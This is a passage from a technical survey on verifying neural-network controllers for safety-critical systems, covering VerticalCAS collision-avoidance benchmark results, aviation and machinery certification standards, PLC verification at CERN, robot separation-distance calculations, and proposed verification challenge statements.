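NNV, another tool in the 2020 competition, reported a violation for all four rates, even with the middle acceleration. At the rate of −19.5, this contradicts every other result in the table. A run that others could replay would settle the conflict.

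### What these results say about the networks

No advice could have prevented the refutations at −25.5 and −28.5, so they are not evidence about the quality of the networks. The rules allow an upward acceleration of at most g/3. At −28.5, a pilot who accelerates at that rate from the start comes within 96 feet of the intruder's altitude, even from the most favourable starting position. At −25.5, a pilot who does the same from 129 feet away comes within 99.5 feet.

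Only the refutation at −22.5 suggests a possible fault in the networks. Full acceleration would have kept the aircraft more than 105 feet apart, and a "strengthen climb" advisory permits no weaker acceleration. But VerticalCAS's designers deliberately penalised a jump from "clear of conflict" to a strengthened advisory, so the networks may be behaving as intended.

The property also has little to do with collisions. Ten seconds after the start, the aircraft still have 15 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. In the VenMAS run at −22.5, they are within 100 feet vertically for a single step and then move apart again. This happens 22 seconds before they lose horizontal separation, so nobody is in danger at that moment. The proof at −19.5 doesn't exclude a near collision, because the analysis stops before one could happen.

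The printed description by Sasaki and colleagues also gives the advised climb rates in feet per second instead of feet per minute, as does the 2020 report. At 1,500 feet per second, the pilot would have to climb faster than sound. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), the original paper, gives the rates in feet per minute, and 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second.

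The unit matters because pilots stop accelerating once they comply with a repeated advisory. From −19.5 feet per second, a pilot accelerating at 7g/24 reaches 25 feet per second in less than five seconds. With a threshold of 1,500, the pilot accelerates for all ten seconds and is then climbing at about 74 feet per second, three times the advised rate. The difference probably doesn't change the results in the table, since the aircraft come closest within the first four seconds.

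It did affect later work. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) presents a method that handles every pilot choice, and the method refuted the property in 0.8 seconds. Its model compares climb rates between −100 and 100 with the threshold of 1,500, so the pilot in the model never complies with an advisory to reach a particular rate.

The second mistake is a sign error. The 2026 equations add one to the countdown every second, although the accompanying text and the 2020 equations both decrease it. A team that follows the 2026 equations would give the networks 26, 27 and 28 seconds instead of 24, 23 and 22.

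### The original proof

Julian and Kochenderfer had already proved a property much closer to what a pilot would want to know, that the aircraft are at least 100 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. Their analysis starts 40 seconds before that moment and covers the full range of altitudes and climb rates.

They divided the states into 3.65 million cells and used Reluplex to find every advisory that the networks could give in each cell. This took 32.8 million queries and 175 processor-hours, or about 0.02 seconds per query. They then calculated which cells the aircraft could reach from one second to the next, allowing for every advisory found and every permitted acceleration. No reachable cell overlapped the collision zone.

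The proof depends on how the pilot is assumed to behave. The reachable cells overlap the zone if pilots may accelerate at up to g/2, or if they may react up to three seconds late. Suppose the aircraft is slightly below the intruder and the system advises a descent, but the pilot keeps climbing for three seconds and ends up above the intruder. The system then advises a climb just as the pilot begins the descent. This can repeat until the aircraft meet.

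Julian and Kochenderfer solved this by adding a rule to the conventional software that stops the system from reversing its advice more than once. With this rule, the proof again succeeds for a three-second delay. They could not have found this remedy by analyzing the networks alone, because the fault comes from the interaction between the networks' advice and a slow pilot.

All these results assume that the intruder stays level. Even under that assumption, six of the eight similar networks that Teuber and colleagues checked failed a requirement that had no time limit.

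### What a certifier asks

A certifier of aircraft software starts with the hazards and asks how each requirement follows from them and how each part of the program follows from a requirement. This property is called *traceability*. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* describes how it works in civil aviation, where the main software guideline is DO-178C. Engineers refine the requirements into what Goodloe calls "actionable specifications", which are precise enough to determine whether an output is right. Tests must then show that the program meets these specifications and does nothing unintended.

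A trained network fits this process badly because no requirement determines whether a particular weight should be 0.37 or 0.36, and a set of training examples is not an actionable specification.

The usual measure of thorough testing fails too. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires tests in which every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, comes out both true and false, and which show that each condition can change the decision by itself. The code for a ReLU network can be a few loops around one decision about whether a total is negative. A single encounter usually produces both negative and positive totals, so one test could cover that decision completely while revealing almost nothing about the network.

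Goodloe considers ACAS Xu one of the more tractable cases. Engineers know how to build a collision-avoidance system without machine learning, so they can write actionable specifications for one. The original table could serve as part of such a specification, because a computer can check the network against it at every grid point. But the table minimises an expected cost and isn't guaranteed to prevent every collision, so showing that the network matches it would not replace a closed-loop proof.

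DO-333 is the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. In a 2019 slide presentation, the avionics maker Collins Aerospace answered "maybe" to whether formal methods can satisfy certification objectives, and said it expected them to replace some testing but not all. For a network, a proof that it meets a stated input-output requirement could replace many tests of that requirement. Engineers would still have to show that the requirement is the right one and that the program on the aircraft computes the same function as the network.

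### Standards and guidance in late 2026

Aviation still lacks a finished standard for developing systems that combine machine learning with conventional software. SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, published by SAE in 2021, analyses why engineers cannot rely on existing standards when they use machine learning. EUROCAE will publish the new standard as ED-324, and SAE will publish it as ARP6983.

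EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication in slides for an August 2025 meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The page for *WG-114*, EUROCAE's half of the committee, still lists ED-324 as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and example uses should follow in June 2027, along with a study of the remaining gaps for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. The ACAS networks learned from a table of known scores, so those gaps affect them less than they affect the competition's spacecraft-docking controller.

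The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its guidance on a series of concept papers that propose "learning assurance", a W-shaped process that adds steps for data and training to the traditional sequence of design and testing. According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, the papers also identify areas that need more research before applicants have efficient and practicable ways to show compliance. An applicant in late 2026 therefore has to agree much of the evidence with the regulator case by case. NASA (2024) has compiled the evidence that a learned component in an aircraft would need.

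EASA and Collins Aerospace studied the role of proofs in a joint project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023. EASA describes the project's focus as opportunities to use formal methods in the design assurance of systems with machine learning, especially neural networks. Slides by Collins Aerospace (2023) present formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for key certification objectives. The slides also compare inputs near the edge of the operating conditions with the abnormal inputs that DO-178C already requires engineers to test.

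The project's example was a network that estimates how much longer a piece of equipment will last. This is a sensible first application because it has requirements that a solver can check, such as that a tiny change in a sensor reading should not make the estimate jump. The example supports the use of proofs for one component, but it doesn't test the harder step of showing that a network's output keeps two moving aircraft safe.

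### A challenge statement for vertical collision avoidance

The following statement uses VerticalCAS, fills gaps in the competition version and corrects its errors. Here h is the intruder's altitude minus the aircraft's, in feet, v is the aircraft's climb rate in feet per second, a is its acceleration and τ is the countdown in seconds.

| Point | Statement |
|---|---|
| System boundary | The nine networks, the code that selects one of them and converts its inputs, and the code that picks the highest-scoring advisory |
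| Plant and timing | Every second, h becomes h − v − a/2, v becomes v + a, and τ becomes τ − 1. The climb rate stays within 2,500 ft/min (41.7 ft/s) up or down. |
| Starting states | τ = 40; h from −3,000 to 3,000; any permitted climb rate; previous advisory "clear of conflict"; intruder in level flight |
| Pilot | Any acceleration up to g/8 in either direction after "clear of conflict"; any from g/4 to g/3 in the advised direction after a first advisory; exactly g/3 after a strengthened one. The pilot reduces the last second's acceleration to avoid overshooting the advised rate, then holds it. |
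| Safety property | For every sequence of pilot choices, the aircraft are more than 100 ft apart vertically at τ = 0 |
| Usefulness | The system stays at "clear of conflict" if the intruder is 2,000 to 3,000 ft above or below and the aircraft's climb rate is within 1 ft/s of zero |
| Text and files | The equations take precedence over the code. The authors publish three full runs with every state, score, advisory and acceleration. |
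| Evidence | A proof covers all real values in the stated ranges and explains how it treats rounding. A counterexample is a complete run that ends with 99.9 ft of separation or less. |
| Graded instances | Pilot delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds, each with and without the rule against a second reversal |

Julian and Kochenderfer's earlier proof suggests that the instance without delay is solvable. Their analysis also suggests that the networks fail with a three-second delay and pass once the software limits reversals. The series should therefore contain both true and false properties, but the challenge's authors would have to confirm this because their pilot model differs slightly from the original.

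Without the usefulness requirement, a system could pass by raising an alarm in every encounter. The 2,000-foot figure comes from the pilot model. A pilot in nearly level flight who accelerates towards the intruder at g/8 reaches the maximum climb or descent rate after about ten seconds and covers less than 1,500 feet in 40 seconds. That leaves more than 500 feet of separation, so an alarm at the start would be unnecessary.

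One weakness of the original property remains. At τ = 0 the aircraft have only just come within 500 feet horizontally, and they may need up to five more seconds to pass each other at a closing speed of 200 feet per second. A harder set of instances should hold τ at zero for five more seconds and require vertical separation throughout, although this would still be too short for a slow overtaking manoeuvre.

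A certifier would also want a source for every number in the statement. The 100 feet comes from the definition of a near mid-air collision, but the accelerations and delays have to come from data on real pilots, and the maximum climb rate from data on the aircraft. If 1% of pilots take four seconds to react, a proof for a three-second delay doesn't cover their encounters, and the safety case has to account for those encounters separately.

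## Posing and judging a challenge in manufacturing

A typical robot cell with a learned component has three parts that matter for safety. A network detects people in camera images or plans the arm's movements. A *programmable logic controller* (PLC) controls the sequence of work. It is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. A safety controller can stop the arm whatever the other two are doing.

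Companies may insist on keeping the network out of the safety function. For *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) installed a camera and a pose-estimation network in two working robot cells. In each cell, a laser scanner stops the robot when someone enters a protective field. The network only records where people walk, which helps an engineer choose a better size for the field. A network error can make this advice wrong but cannot disable the scanner, and the companies agreed to the installation only on that condition.

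### What engineers already verify

An *interlock* is a rule that blocks a dangerous action. One example is "the motor is off at the end of every PLC cycle in which the gate is open". Rules like this suit formal verification because they concern a few signals and a short program.

*PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022) describes a tool that CERN developed to verify PLC programs and released as open source in 2020. The tool translates a program into a graph of its possible steps, simplifies the graph, and passes it to a model checker such as CBMC. CERN (2016) applied the method to a magnet test plant's safety system, which permits or forbids potentially dangerous tests. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025) have since developed, with the German research centre GSI, a verification service for safety-critical PLC programs. They note that IEC 61508, the general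 standard for functional safety, and IEC 61511, the standard for the process industry, both recommend formal methods.

### A network inside a PLC program

Much less has been published on PLC programs that contain a neural network. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues describe their paper, *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (2023), as the first attempt they know of to verify such a program. It concerns a cooling tower at CERN, not a robot cell.

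The network has four hidden layers of eight units. It receives three temperatures and chooses a fan speed and one of three modes: ventilation, showering (spraying without the fan) or bypass. The table shows how long three tools took to check six properties:

| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Example or counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each mode can occur (average) | 4,932 s | 454 s | under 1 s | Yes |
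| Each range of fan speeds can occur (average) | 6,162 s | 1,741 s | under 1 s | Yes |
| In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60–100% | 2,469 s | 1,049 s | Not possible | Yes |
| Ventilation continues if all temperatures rise | 144 s | 727 s | under 1 s | Yes |
| The softmax calculation does not overflow | 11 s | Not possible | Not possible | No |
| Small input changes do not change the mode | 3,517 s | 2,820 s | Not possible | Yes |

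Only the results for the third and fourth properties indicate faults. For the first two, finding an example is the desired result. Any controller with several modes must violate the last property somewhere. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues replayed the fan-speed counterexample in a simulator for the Siemens PLC and reproduced the fault.

The specialised network verifier, nnenum, was by far the fastest, but it needed a hand-translated copy of the network that left out the softmax layers and split the two outputs into separate networks. It therefore could not check properties that involve both outputs. PLCverif was slow but checked every property on the PLC code itself.

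Exhaustive testing did better than PLCverif and Z3 in this case. With inputs limited to one decimal place, there were 273,921 combinations, and a program tested them all in 288 seconds. A fourth input with 100 possible values would increase the time to eight hours. The result applies to the plant only if the deployed program rounds its inputs the same way.

The published assertions need checking before the properties are reused. One treats the fan speed as a percentage and another as a fraction. Ventilation appears to be mode 0 in one assertion and mode 2 in another. The fan-speed assertion also lacks the "not" that the others have, so as printed it requires the fault rather than ruling it out. The simulator run still suggests that the fault is real. *Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program* (2023) makes the PLC code, C code and verifier inputs public, so an assessor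 can find out which version the tools checked. According to CERN's *BE ICS activities*, the network was not yet in use.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) builds the rule for keeping a safe distance from people into the controller of a UR10e robot arm. The guarantee depends on correct position data from the sensors. Neither Parma and colleagues nor Bajrami and colleagues verified their body-tracking software.

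### The protective separation distance

Many cells use *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before contact. The standard's formula gives the minimum distance S at which the robot must begin to react. With the terms defined in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), it can be written for constant speeds as:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

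- v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, taken as 1.6 m/s if nothing measures it.
- v_r is the robot's speed towards the person.
- T_r is the reaction time before braking starts, and T_s is the stopping time.
- S_s is the distance the robot covers while stopping.
- C is the intrusion distance, which allows for the part of the body that may enter the field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

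Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s. Parma and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², so the robot stops in 0.4 seconds and covers 0.2 metres while braking. If the last three terms add up to 0.25 metres, then

S = 1.6 × 0.55 + 1 × 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 1.48 metres

Both the person and the robot keep moving during the reaction time, so every extra 0.1 seconds adds (1.6 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.26 metres. The added distance is the same whether the network takes 0.1 seconds longer or misses the person in one image from a camera that takes ten images per second.

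Bajrami and colleagues found that the protective distance in one of their cells could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. At the speeds in this example, an extra delay of 0.12 seconds would cancel that reduction.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives a much smaller distance for the UR10e, 0.236 metres before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty in the person's position. The calculation assumes a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, only two cycles of the robot's control loop. It also assumes that a robot moving at 5 m/s stops in 0.1 seconds within 0.05 metres. Under steady braking, the robot would travel 0.25 metres in that time, so the figure is not a safe basis for planning a cell.

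### Deriving the network's requirement

Suppose a network takes over the scanner's job. The camera takes an image every p seconds, the network needs at most L seconds per image, and it misses a person in at most m consecutive images. The rest of the chain, up to the start of braking, takes at most T₀ seconds. In the worst case, the person crosses the boundary just after an image, so

T_r = (m + 1)p + L + T₀

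With ten images per second, L = 0.1 and T₀ = 0.05, the required distance is 1.74 metres with no misses, 2.00 with one and 2.26 with two.

If the cell has room for a stop distance of 2.1 metres, the formula allows a reaction time of about 0.388 seconds. The requirement on the network is then

(m + 1)p + L ≤ 0.338 seconds

A network has 0.138 seconds to process each image if it is allowed to miss one, but only 0.038 seconds if it is allowed to miss two. With a camera that takes 30 images per second, the network would be allowed to miss six in a row at L = 0.1. But those six images span only a fifth of a second, and the network may miss them all for the same reason, so the faster camera does not make the requirement much easier to meet.

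The safety controller, which is conventional software, can enforce the limit on L by starting a timer for each image and stopping the robot if the result is late. It cannot enforce the limit on m, because a missed person and an empty floor produce the same result. A single miss could restart the robot while someone is standing next to it, so the restart rule should require at least m + 1 consecutive images in which nobody is detected inside the stop distance.

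### What differs from aviation

Unlike an aircraft, a robot cell usually has a safe fallback, which is to stop. Stopping still needs some care, since an arm might drop a heavy part when it loses power.

A cell is also enclosed. Engineers can measure the floor, fix the lighting and restrict who enters, so they can describe its operating conditions far more precisely than an airport's. However, the standard walking speed does not cover someone who runs. At 3 m/s, the 1.48 metres in the example would become 2.25 metres.

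Cells change more often than aircraft designs. A new product may need a different gripper, a faster movement or another table, and each change can invalidate a proof that covers only one layout. Changes to the safety system also require a new risk assessment, which made the companies working with Bajrami and colleagues reluctant to alter a cell that had already passed its acceptance tests. Bajrami and colleagues also cite a survey of German system integrators in which only 32% thought a data-supported reassessment of a working cell was worthwhile. A proof that treats speeds and distances as variables would help because a new layout would need only a short calculation.

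Unnecessary stops reduce a robot's output. In 15,000 simulated seconds, Parma and colleagues' robot completed 41 laps of its task with a conventional separation rule and 994 with a controller that could also swerve away from the person. Swerving can bring the arm into contact with equipment, so they also developed a version whose average deviation from the planned path was 63% smaller.

People passing through a large protective field cause frequent stops, but a small field forces the robot to move more slowly, so neither size is always more productive. Bajrami and colleagues replay recorded walking paths against each permitted field and choose the one with the lowest total loss. Productivity in their two cells rose by an average of 9%.

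### The rules in late 2026

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares its 2011 and 2025 editions. The new edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate specification for collaborative robots, and makes the separation-distance formula binding. It also sets minimum reliability levels for specific safety functions and requires the integrator to document their response times. It no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can work safely near a robot depends on the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. A proof about the arm or the neural network alone would therefore not be enough to show that the application is safe.

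The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date confirmed in a Northern Ireland Assembly document on the July 2026 amendment. The regulation's strictest category includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", whose manufacturers must involve an independent assessment body. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space. Their manufacturers must make it possible to record data on safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

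It is unclear whether a network that no longer learns after installation counts as "self-evolving". The certification company Intertek (2025) thinks it does, because training has already produced behaviour that nobody programmed. This interpretation is not a legal ruling, and "evolving" could just as easily mean that the behaviour changes during use. The category covers only systems that ensure safety functions, so a network that only plans movements while an independent scanner ensures safety should fall outside it.

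Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation, concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Someone designing a manufacturing cell now therefore knows the general machinery rules but not the final requirements for its AI.

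The technical standards are also incomplete. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes risks and methods for using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and using AI to design safety functions. It was published in January 2024, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* page still lists the requirements as a project. The comment period for a draft of the examples closed in April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* page.

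### A challenge statement for a robot cell

The following challenge puts the network in the safety function, since otherwise a safety proof would not need to mention it.

| Point | Statement |
|---|---|
| System boundary | One robot arm, a camera, the person-detection network, the PLC program and the safety controller's program |
| Plant and timing | The arm moves at up to 1 m/s and brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more. The camera takes ten images per second. The safety controller treats a result that takes longer than 0.1 s as a detection. Braking starts within 0.05 s of a detection. |
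| Starting states | The arm is at rest, with people at any distance |
| People | Any number, each moving in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s |
| Network contract | Distance errors of at most 0.1 m; at most one consecutive miss per person; at most 20 false alarms and late results in any ten minutes |
| Stop and restart | The arm stops if the network reports anyone within 2.1 m. It restarts after three consecutive results with nobody inside that distance. |
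| Safety property | No person is ever within 0.15 m of the arm while it is moving |
| Throughput | A work cycle takes 15 s without interruptions. In any ten minutes in which nobody comes within 2.3 m, the arm completes at least 36 cycles. Each false alarm costs at most 3 s. |
| Reconfiguration | The proof treats the arm's speed, its braking and the stop distance as variables |
| Text and files | The equations take precedence over the code. The authors publish three full runs and one recorded shift of people's movements. |
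| Evidence | A proof covers both programs and every network that meets the contract. Tests of the contract use separate approaches by people, not separate images. A counterexample is a complete run in which a moving arm comes within 0.14 m of a person. |
| Graded instances | Zero, one and two consecutive misses, each at arm speeds of 0.5 and 1 m/s |

The main instance should be provable. If the network reports 2.1 metres, the person may be only 2.0 metres away. With one miss, the person and the arm together cover at most 1.75 metres before the arm stops, leaving at least 0.25 metres between them. With two misses at 1 m/s, they cover 2.01 metres, so the arm can hit the person. The other four instances should be provable too.

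The throughput requirement rules out a network that reports a person in every image. Twenty 3-second interruptions take one minute, which is the time needed for four of the 40 possible cycles. The camera takes 6,000 images in ten minutes, so the network may raise a false alarm in at most one image in 300.

The contract is the hardest part to support with evidence. As with the test images for perception contracts, 3,000 independent approaches without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 0.1%. In a cell that people approach 200 times per shift, a 0.1% rate would still mean about one violation every five shifts. On that evidence alone, an assessor should require a laser scanner or another independent way to stop the arm.
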